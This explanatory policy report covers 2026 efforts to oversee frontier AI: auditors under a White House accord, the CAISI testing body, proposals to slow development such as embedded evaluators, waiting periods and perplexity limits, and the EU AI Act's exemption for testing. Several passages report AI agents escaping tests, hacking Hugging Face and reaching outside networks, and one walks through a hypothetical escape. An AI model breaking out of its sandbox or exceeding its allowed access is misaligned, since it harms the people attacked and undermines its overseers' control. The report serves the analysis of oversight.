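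On 3 December the force met the six signatories and agreed the first dates. The table sets these dates against the four layers, using the summary of the White House statement in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

| Layer | What the companies agreed to do | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Announce a plan and timetable by 31 December 2026, and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027 | How demanding the minimum standards must be |
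| Internal team | Form it by 31 December 2026 | Whether it can stop a training run |
| External auditor | Hire one by 31 December 2026 | Who qualifies, when the audit must finish, and who may read it |
| Board committee | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance | What happens if the committee finds a failure |

By early December, the signatories had mostly agreed on when they would begin, not on the details of the audits. The dates still help outsiders, who can ask each company in January whether it has an auditor and who it is. The audits themselves will be harder to judge, because an auditor who hopes for another contract has a reason to be lenient. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quotes a statement that the companies are to "hire" their auditors, whereas METR takes no payment for its reviews.

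### The federal testing body

The US government also has its own evaluators at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards institute. In autumn 2026, as the administration replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official language, CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

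In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it test their models before and after release. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or no safeguards. Staff from other agencies can take part in the evaluations, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

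A company can probably end this access whenever it likes. NIST describes the agreements as voluntary collaboration, and its announcement gives no minimum term, notice period or penalty for a company that stops sharing models. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that no developer or federal official has a legal duty to listen to CAISI, so nobody has to act on the results.

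In June Trump ordered a second voluntary arrangement that lets the government review a frontier model for up to 30 days before release (Hayes, Jolson and colleagues, *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, 2026). The law firm King & Spalding noted that an earlier draft had reportedly allowed 90 days. The order also set up classified tests of models' hacking abilities. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google called the order an important step. The administration kept the detailed framework confidential, and in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a group of advocates asked Trump to publish it. Without the framework, outsiders can't tell what a company has agreed to, so they would struggle to notice if the company stopped complying.

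A company that refused to cooperate might still face government pressure. In 2026 the administration used export controls to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models for a time, and it delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before it went offline, but that CAISI's findings had little influence and that senior officials and business leaders with access to the president mattered more. A developer that shares its models with CAISI therefore can't count on a good test result to protect it from such restrictions.

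CAISI has little money for this work. It received $10 million in fiscal 2026, as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) puts that at about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute. Transformer counts half of a two-year loan as part of CAISI's budget, which brings it to $15 million, and says the British institute has almost six times as much. Both comparisons imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million.

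The British institute has no direct regulatory powers either, but its work is more visible than CAISI's. OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the British testers found and none that CAISI found. The British institute's larger staff and budget probably explain part of the difference, though some of CAISI's findings may be classified.

CAISI has also lost some of its independence. In April the White House removed the centre's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. His successor resigned within months. In May the Commerce Department took a section on the testing agreements off its website without explanation, and in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments. In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according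 to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Some observers told Associated Press that this could bring the centre more influence and funding, while critics feared that officials would soften its findings to suit the industry. The public could not easily detect such a change, because it can no longer read new assessments.

### What legislation would have changed

The FRONTIER Act, which Congress has considered but not passed, contains many of the accord's principles. The law firm Crowell & Moring lists internal risk management, strong corporate governance and independent outside evaluation. The bill would mainly have changed who could suspend these promises. A signatory can now decide for itself to drop its auditor and face only criticism. The signatories conceded in the accord that writing their promises into law might make sense "over time".

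States have moved faster. Illinois now requires safety audits, and California has created a process for validating AI auditors, whereas the accord has no rule on who may conduct audits.

Two other federal proposals concern CAISI. One bill, which the House science committee approved unanimously, would give the centre $20 million a year and establish it in law, so that a president could not abolish it so easily. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISI needs about $100 million. The other proposal, a draft called the Great American AI Act, would have CAISI license the organisations that audit frontier models. Developers would have to employ a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations.

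## The 2026 plans for developers to slow down together

The White House accord commits its signatories to controls and audits but does not limit how fast they improve their models. About two weeks before the signing, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly backed a call to slow down. A developer that slows down alone lets its rivals catch up or pull ahead, so the leaders' plans depended on other developers slowing down too.

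Before the developers took an interest in the idea, *Coordinated Pausing*, a paper from the research group GovAI, had proposed that a developer pause some of its work whenever one of its models fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Other developers would be told of the failure and pause related work too, and all would resume only after meeting safety thresholds. In the mildest version, only public pressure would hold them to this.

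In July 2026 employees of the AI companies took up the cause. By 28 July 1,134 of them had signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", nearly a quarter anonymously, according to akrolsmir's copy of the list, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Anthropic employed 533 of the signatories, OpenAI 330 and Google 191. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also signed, and on 6 September he published an essay asking for "extreme caution" and for voluntary slowdowns until the laboratories had shared safety standards, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026). Six days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*.

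### Amodei's three steps

In June, Amodei had already called for mandatory tests of whether models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, escape control, or automate AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In September he went further and asked developers to improve their models more slowly.

Amodei gave two reasons. The first was that, since about that summer, AI had been speeding up its own development, a process known as *recursive self-improvement*. The second was the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents that behaved as badly as OpenAI's but were more capable could take over the internet with a *botnet*, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

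He thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He compared studying them to learning human psychology from bacteria. Current models are much better subjects, so he believes an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk. By "pacing" he means that companies should take enough time to make each model safe, rather than halt training, and that outsiders should confirm they have done so.

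His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Every frontier developer takes in embedded evaluators. Anthropic committed itself to this step whatever its rivals did.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as that is possible, while keeping their restrictions on chip exports.

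The second step depends on the first, since a company can hardly trust a rival's promise to slow down if nobody can see what the rival is doing. Amodei did not want to wait for legislation. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes a passage in which he wrote that companies should set standards voluntarily in the meantime. He expected this to go better with permanent evaluators in place.

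By the end of November, Amodei was asking for a law. In the second part of the essay, he outlined a bill with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and measures to pace the frontier. Under the bill, a government could block a model's training or internal use as well as its release. States could pass stricter laws, and companies that complied would remain liable for harm they caused through carelessness.

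### What the other leaders endorsed, and what they did

Sam Altman went furthest, agreeing that developers needed to pace frontier development and promising that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-level access. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote only "Dario is right", as Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reported. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

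OpenAI did slow down that month, halting its most capable models after one reached the internet and then withholding GPT-6.1 Astra. But it did so because of its own incident and test results, not because of an agreement with Anthropic. By signing the White House accord, xAI and Google promised to have an outside auditor or evaluator, though not one with an employee's access. Google also released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). These releases broke no promise, because Hassabis's endorsement included no commitment to any particular speed.

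Jensen Huang of Nvidia disagreed with the approach. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership* quotes him as saying that a company that lacks confidence in the safety of its product should not release it. That rule would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during a test inside OpenAI. President Trump also rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", and Beijing was dismissive too.

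### Embedded evaluators

Evaluators used to comment on a finished model or a report about one. An embedded evaluator can watch a model being trained, follow the decisions about it and talk to the people who make them. Amodei cites banking as a precedent, where supervisors sometimes work inside a large bank because its staff know its risks better than any outsider could.

Anthropic appointed Accenture first, on 18 September. Faculty, Accenture's AI business, is to attack Anthropic's models to find weaknesses, test their safeguards and assess whether they behave as intended. The two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. Anthropic acknowledged in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report.

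METR followed on 15 October. Six of its employees received Anthropic hardware, desks and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They may not see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic worries that the architecture could leak because evaluators can also work for its competitors, but that it will generally try to share such details when the stakes justify it. Binding agreements cover the six, and even METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see their work.

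Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access:

- Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that reviews the chemical and biological part of the August Risk Report, is in this tier.
- In the middle tier they get more information and can publish without approval, but Anthropic can redact what they write. They may object to a redaction in public without disclosing what it hides.
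- The top tier, which METR occupies, adds employee-like access to similar publication rights.

METR can therefore publish a finding that Anthropic dislikes, and Anthropic can delete only material in narrow categories fixed in advance. These terms came out of a dispute. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers published, to protect trade secrets. METR responded with its own proposals, including private interviews with staff, timely publication and openness about the limits on access.

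Timely publication matters because a developer's rivals don't know about a breach until the evaluator tells them, even if the evaluator notices it within a week. In the simple model of the incentive to leave an agreement, cheating broke even when detection took three months. An evaluator who published only once a quarter could leave rivals uninformed for about that long.

Anthropic pays one of the evaluators, Accenture, directly for now, though it would prefer the money to come from governments or a common fund. It was also discussing a pilot with METR that METR would pay for itself, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*. METR can probably afford this, because it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August.

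The arrangement with Accenture appears to conflict with Anthropic's own standards. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires evaluators to be independent, and rules out owning shares in the company or depending on it for money or operations. But Accenture receives money from Anthropic and is the largest user of its programming tool, Claude Code, as Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. An unfavourable report could damage a supplier Accenture relies on.

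Anthropic also chooses who evaluates it. No federal law requires the company to have embedded evaluators, so it could presumably remove them, subject to their contracts, whereas a bank cannot remove its supervisors. Anthropic would still have reason to keep METR, because METR could tell the public it had been removed, and people would wonder what it had been about to find.

Six people may also be too few. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs expects them to spend most of their time just keeping up with internal documents, and notes that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. He considers the project a pilot and wants the number of evaluators to grow with the models' capabilities. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security, by contrast, called the project exactly the oversight people had been asking for. Both comments appear in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants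 independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*.

Developers have a reason to be careful about what they share. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the other, attackers probed its systems. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive, but an evaluator embedded at several laboratories would be an attractive target for anyone who wanted secrets from all of them.

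### Waiting periods

A waiting period limits how soon a new model can help to build the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day waiting period as an experiment. During this time, when a newly trained model advances the frontier, its staff may use it for safety work but not for research on future models. Amodei wants a law that sets the period at 60 to 90 days at first and lets a qualified agency extend it considerably.

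He compares the rule to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, which keeps a chain reaction from running away. If each model helps to build its successor in 120 days, a 14-day wait lengthens the cycle by about 12 per cent and a 90-day wait lengthens it by 75 per cent. If automation cuts the work to 30 days, the 14-day wait lengthens the cycle by 47 per cent and the 90-day wait makes it four times as long. The rule is mild while progress is slow but has more effect as progress speeds up. A 14-day wait allows at most about 26 successive models a year, each helping to build the next, and a 90-day wait allows about four.

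The example exaggerates the delay, because the developer can keep working with its previous model while it waits. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) uses a fuller forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. Lifland estimated how much each measure would delay two milestones if developers followed it throughout the period of rapid automation.

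| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day waiting period | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians of wide distributions. Lifland also assumed, generously, that the longer wait would start in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement in a model. Amodei's version covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a developer could improve a model in steps that are each too small to count. The exemption for safety work could also grow, as the testing exception for Los Alamos's small nuclear experiments did. A model that writes better monitoring software may well produce code that is useful for training too.

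Outsiders cannot tell whether a company is keeping to a waiting period, because the company can break it without releasing anything. An embedded evaluator with access to records of internal use could check. This is probably the clearest case in which Amodei's first step would let others verify a promise about pace.

### Shared limits based on perplexity

On 22 November, Pachocki made the most specific proposal for a common limit. He wants developers to agree on a point in model development that none of them will pass until they have reached a concrete safety milestone, and then to agree on the next limit. One such milestone might be a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. He would define the limits using several measurements, including *perplexity*.

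Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one *token* at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Suppose that a passage has four tokens, and that the model gave the correct ones probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. Its log-perplexity, also called its loss, is the average of the negative logarithms of these numbers:

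(0.69 + 1.39 + 0.69 + 1.39) / 4 = 1.04.

Its perplexity is *e*^1.04, or about 2.8. On average, the model was as unsure as if it were choosing between 2.8 equally likely tokens. A better model that gave every correct token probability 0.5 would have a log-perplexity of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2.

OpenAI published the log-perplexity of its own models on a sample of its internal code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 scored about 0.91, and recent models score below 0.8. A model that scored about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities to appear at scores between 0.68 and 0.70 but does not know what they will be. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, that range corresponds to a perplexity of about 2.

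Loss has a practical advantage over a test of dangerous abilities because developers measure it throughout pre-training and can often forecast it from smaller runs, so a company could stop before crossing a limit. Altman supported the plan. Microsoft reported a score of 0.819 for the base model of its MAI-2, close to that of the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The two companies could compare scores because OpenAI shared its test data and both use the same *tokenizer*, the program that splits text into tokens.

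A limit on perplexity could still miss dangerous progress because it leaves out what happens after pre-training, as Kaplan objected and Pachocki admits. Mowshowitz observed in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Almost all of OpenAI's progress in between came from post-training and from teaching models to reason step by step. A developer could get around a limit by stopping pre-training just short of it and putting the spare computing power into reinforcement learning.

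A developer could also alter the score without changing the model's ability. If the limit is 0.78 and a model's total loss on a passage is 12, a tokenizer that cuts the passage into 16 tokens gives a score of 12/16 = 0.75, which is past the limit. With a tokenizer that cuts it into 15 longer tokens, an equally good model would score 12/15 = 0.80 and could continue. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads AI at Microsoft, suggested measuring the loss for each byte of text instead, which would remove this loophole. A developer could still leave most of the computer code out of pre-training, which would worsen the model's score on OpenAI's test, and add it later. Laboratories would need to agree on the test data and keep it out of their training.

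The limit might also come too late. No text is perfectly predictable, so the loss cannot fall below some minimum, and nobody knows what that minimum is. Near the minimum, a very small drop in loss could mean a large gain in ability. Nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which loss in the past, either.

When PYMNTS published *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, Pachocki had not proposed a number or a date for the first limit. The largest developers had not agreed on the measure either. Anthropic prefers tests of what models can do, which would catch gains from reinforcement learning but give less warning. Pachocki's proposal allows both, since he suggested using perplexity along with other measurements.

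### Anthropic's six-week delay

That autumn, Anthropic postponed the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The company wanted to protect the new model's weights better against theft and to improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. Amodei wrote that no security or safety incident, or credible suspicion of one, had caused the delay.

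Anthropic moved more than 100 employees to safety and security work, in addition to dozens it had already moved, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. It also set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* reported that the company postponed the general release of some advanced models and limited the internal use of one while testing continued.

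Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be about half of a three-month lead. Lifland estimated, however, that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, although he thought his model somewhat underestimated the effect. They can both be right, because Amodei was describing what Anthropic gives up in competition, while Lifland was estimating how much later the danger would arrive, assuming that Anthropic went on with the rest of its research. OpenAI's experience in August supports Lifland, since its other projects quickly absorbed most of the computing power it took away from Astra.

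The conditions for restarting leave the decision with Anthropic, which will extend the delay if "we are not satisfied" with its progress by January. Rivals cannot tell from this what would satisfy it. Outsiders also have to take the company's word that it would otherwise have started in November, but METR's team had been inside for several weeks by then and could in principle compare Anthropic's earlier plans with what it did. Anyone else would have little chance of noticing if pre-training began in December.

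Anthropic had been careful not to promise investors anything of the kind. As it prepared to sell shares to the public, it stated in its securities filing that Amodei's call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines". The delay was therefore a decision about one model, not a commitment Anthropic could later break.

### Antitrust limits on coordination

A company can adopt any of Anthropic's measures so far on its own. Agreeing on them with a competitor is legally much riskier. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement between rivals to produce less or release products later can look like a cartel. Amodei acknowledged that some of the most useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support.

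Good intentions may not be a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers had agreed not to compete on price and argued that cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous. AI developers would have a better case for a common method of measuring risk, since companies in many industries write safety standards together. Common limits like Pachocki's are more open to legal challenge because they would directly restrict what each company may build. Plaintiffs sued over alleged coordination to slow AI before any such limit existed.

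A company may lawfully copy a rival's public decision if it decides independently. This favours Amodei's method of announcing a measure and hoping others will follow, but it also weakens the result, because each company can stop whenever it likes. Congress could exempt safety agreements from antitrust law. It could also impose the limits itself, as Amodei now proposes. Developers would then not need to agree with one another, and none could suspend the limits alone.

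### Keeping models for internal use

On 24 November, Axios reported that many staff at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released, and were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop.

Keeping a model inside the company protects the public from users who would misuse it, but does little about a model that acts on its own, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. It could also speed up the development that Amodei wants to slow, because the company could still use its best model for AI research, while everyone else could no longer see what the model could do. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Amodei's proposed law would cover internal use for this reason, and a waiting period is aimed almost entirely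 at internal use.

### Objections to the plans

Critics in the industry suspect that the leading developers want rules that protect them from competition. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video startup Argil, argued that developers with many lawyers would write the rules and then shut others out. He also complained that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but doesn't discuss aligning the officials who could stop it.

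A waiting period is an odd way to shut out competitors, because it binds the company that has just trained the most capable model and gives others time to catch up. Le Pogam has a better case against mandatory audits and risk assessments, which cost a large company proportionately less than a newcomer. Amodei wants a defined procedure to prevent officials from making arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland doubts that any procedure can avoid disputed judgements while the science of risk assessment is so immature, but he would still rather have the government make them than the companies.

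Others doubt that companies can police themselves. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports most of the proposed law but sees little to stop a determined company from gaming the required audits and risk reports. He points out that Anthropic kept its own policy alongside the framework it wrote to comply with California's law. He also thinks the laboratories have partly retreated from the promise of employee-like access because they have so much intellectual property to protect. Amodei agrees that nobody should rely on self-regulation alone, and offers his company's voluntary steps as a start, which legislators can at least examine before they write the rules into law.

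The AI Futures Project objects that the plans would slow AI far too little. Lifland believes making the risk very small will take many years, not the year or two that Amodei hoped to gain in September. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, use the pause to show China that the United States is serious, and try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. He would also rather cap the computing power used for AI research than set rules that depend on each model's capabilities. A cap would stop a developer from moving chips from a restricted model to another.

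Amodei argues against a pause partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build advanced AI first. He also expects great benefits from the technology and believes that developers can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this, but Mowshowitz finds no explanation of how the company would decide that. Lifland shares some of the concern about authoritarian states. If negotiations failed and China were determined to race, he would resume development, but as slowly as the United States could without losing. Mowshowitz would like Amodei to say whether he would welcome an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. If so, a verifiable agreement with China could answer his main objection. Otherwise, his disagreement with those who want a pause is about more than getting everyone to join.

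## The European Union's exemption for research and testing

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is binding law, so a developer cannot drop its duties under the Act as Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. Only the EU's legislature can change those duties. However, the Act does not apply to most research and testing before a model reaches the market, so a developer can still stay outside it for a time. The legislature's July 2026 amendments, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, left this exemption unchanged.

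### Duties for the largest models

The Act puts duties on *providers*, the companies that develop AI and market it under their own names. One chapter covers general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks, and sets stricter duties for those that pose a *systemic risk*, meaning a risk of large-scale harm. The Act presumes such a risk if training took more than 10^25 FLOP. A model below that threshold can qualify on other criteria, according to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*. The EU threshold is a tenth of California's and about a fiftieth of the compute used in the largest known training run.

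The provider of such a model must evaluate it, which includes attacking it to find weaknesses. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from the model's "development, the placing on the market, or the use" (Springlex, *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, 2024). It must report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. These duties have applied since August 2025. Providers must also notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, when they are developing such a model (European Commission, *General FAQ*). Officials may therefore hear of it before its release.

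### The Commission's powers since August 2026

For the first year, the Commission could not enforce these duties and depended on companies to cooperate. In May 2026 OpenAI offered it access to a new cybersecurity model, but Anthropic had not offered access to its Mythos model after four or five meetings, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*.

Since 2 August the Commission has been able to demand information and access, and to order a provider to restrict or withdraw a model. It can also fine a provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, the news agency AWP reported in *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. The percentage sets the limit for turnovers above €500 million, so a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. In the simple model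 of the incentive to leave a commitment, the law now sets part of the cost *C*.

The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) contains the detailed rules, which allow deeper access than any developer has volunteered. The Commission can ask for access to a model's weights, its source code and the computers that run it, and for all the access that employees have. It can also make the company switch off logs that would show what the evaluators looked at. When the Commission appoints outside experts, it must consider whether they had contracts with a provider in the previous 12 months, so Accenture, which Anthropic pays, might struggle to qualify.

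In an urgent case, the Commission can keep a model off the market based on a preliminary finding, before it opens formal proceedings. In other cases, it must give the provider at least 21 days to respond to its preliminary findings. It has up to five years after the conduct ended to impose a fine. Only 40 of the 140 people in the Commission's AI Office worked on safety before these powers took effect, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

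A ban from the market would also leave the developer free to use the model internally, unless the Act covers internal use as well.

### What the exception covers

The Act has two exceptions for research, both in Article 2 (Future of Life Institute, *Article 2*). Article 2(6) exempts AI that a developer has built and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Pistillo (2025) argues in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* that a model a company intends to sell does not qualify, even while researchers are using it, because it has more than one purpose. Recital 25, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, supports this reading because it keeps any other AI system used for research under the Act. A developer that automates its research with its best commercial model therefore could not rely on Article 2(6).

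Article 2(8) is broader and exempts research, testing and development on an AI model or system before the provider places it on the market or puts it into service. *Placing on the market* means first supplying it in the EU, in the course of a commercial activity, for distribution or use. *Putting into service* applies only to systems (models together with the software around them) and includes a developer supplying a system for its own use.

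The last sentence of Article 2(8) limits the exclusion: "Testing in real world conditions shall not be covered by that exclusion." The Act defines such testing as temporarily testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. For example, an employer might test hiring software on real applicants. The legislators evidently had planned trials in mind, not a model that gets out of a simulation by accident.

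The Act's definition of "general-purpose AI model" excludes any model that a developer uses for research, development or prototyping before placing it on the market. The lawyer Zhang Ying, writing in Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), calls this clause fatal given the summer's escapes. If an unreleased model is not legally a general-purpose model, its developer has no duty under the Act to evaluate it or report what it does. The Commission would presumably have no right to inspect it either.

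### Models in development and internal use

The Commission's guidelines narrow this gap. According to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, they count a model's life from the start of its large pre-training run and include the provider's later development of it. The provider's duties then cover that whole period. The guidelines are consistent with Article 2(8) if a provider that markets a model must also have managed the risks of developing it. A company that plans a European release would therefore have to comply from the start, while one that never releases the model might never have to.

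The Code of Practice, which providers can voluntarily follow to show that they comply, is more explicit. Pistillo quotes its main promise, that a provider will continue developing, selling or using a model only if it finds the systemic risks acceptable. As with the similar promise that companies made in Seoul, the company judges what is acceptable, but a regulator can now ask how it did so. Signatories must also tell the Commission how they have used a model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models, and outline how they intend to develop the model over the next six months. The Code lists the ability to automate AI research among the sources of systemic risk.

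OpenAI and Anthropic both signed the Code, as Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* noted. Meta refused to sign. It must still obey the Act but has not made the Code's additional promises about development.

The Code does not settle whether the Act covers a model that a company uses only internally. Pistillo thinks it usually does. If a developer builds a new model into a coding agent and gives the agent to engineers in its Dublin office, the developer has put a system into service for its own use in the EU. Under Recital 97, a model inside such a system counts as placed on the market, so the duties for models apply too. Pistillo adds that, under the opposite reading, the Act would oddly cover weaker internal systems but not those built on the most capable models.

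The same recital also supports the other side, because it frees a provider from the duties when it uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A developer could say that its research is such a process. The Commission could answer that a model that helps train the next commercial model is essential to a product. A developer might also keep the model away from its European staff, and Pistillo concedes that nobody yet knows how regulators will interpret "in the Union".

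### An escape, step by step

Suppose an American developer has trained a model with 10^26 FLOP and has so far used it only in tests. Its staff switch off the safeguards and ask the model to break into a simulated network. The model gets out onto the internet and copies files from a company in Lyon.

1. **Is the model large enough?** It is ten times over the threshold, so the Act would presume a systemic risk if the model counted as a general-purpose model.
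2. **Has the developer placed it on the market?** It has supplied the model to nobody. On a narrow reading, the analysis ends here, because Article 2(8) excludes the test and the definition leaves out the model.
3. **Does the escape change this?** On a broad reading it does, because the model has now had an effect on the European market.
4. **Was it a test in real-world conditions?** The Commission could argue that it became one when the model reached a real company. The developer would answer that it had planned a simulation. It would have a weaker answer if it had deliberately given the model live internet access. But even if Article 2(8) no longer protects the test, the Commission still has to show that the duties for marketed models apply to this one.

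Barry Scannell, a lawyer at William Fry, defends the narrow reading. He told Euronews that the Act "very clearly" does not apply to development and testing, and that its drafters never envisaged agents escaping from tests. He thought it "a bit of a stretch" to say that a developer has put an escaped agent into service. An unnamed Commission official gave Euronews the broad reading, under which the Commission will not enforce the Act during testing but can do so once a model gets out and affects the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports both views.

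Scannell has the stronger argument about the law's wording, because affecting the market is not the same as supplying it, and the company in Lyon received no product. The official is more persuasive about the law's purpose, since a victim suffers the same harm whether or not the model is for sale. The Commission's legal position is considerably stronger if the developer had already used the model for something besides tests or had released an earlier version.

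| What the developer had done before the escape | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Used the model only in tests | The Act does not apply | The Act applies once the model affects the EU market |
| Let staff in the EU use it for ordinary work | The Act does not apply, because internal use is not a release | The Act applies, because the developer put the model into service |
| Released an earlier version of it in the EU | The Act does not apply to the new version until its release | The Act applies, because both versions are one model with one life |
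| Released the same model in the EU | The Act applies | The Act applies |

The narrow reading also gives developers an awkward incentive. A developer that locks away a dangerous model after an escape, as OpenAI sensibly did with the model behind the Hugging Face attack, may never have to answer for it under the Act, while one that fixes and releases the model takes on all the Act's duties.

### The Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

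OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their incidents before the public heard of them, officials said on 31 July in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The Commission's power to fine took effect two days later. In Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators*, the Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, called the timing "an uncomfortable coincidence" and criticised Europe's silence.

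In late August Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, confirmed that it had sent its first requests for information, which went to more than 30 companies. On 9 October the Commission called a special meeting of its scientific panel about models that escape control, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, one of the critics of Anthropic's abandoned pledge, chairs the panel. The panel's experts warned that many incidents might be going unreported.

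Five days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient. The requests cover security, outside evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models. In *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, Constantin (2026) added that the security questions include whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

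The Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both companies in December 2026 or January 2027, according to people who spoke to Bloomberg for *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. A spokesperson publicly confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. The Commission has not found that either company broke the law.

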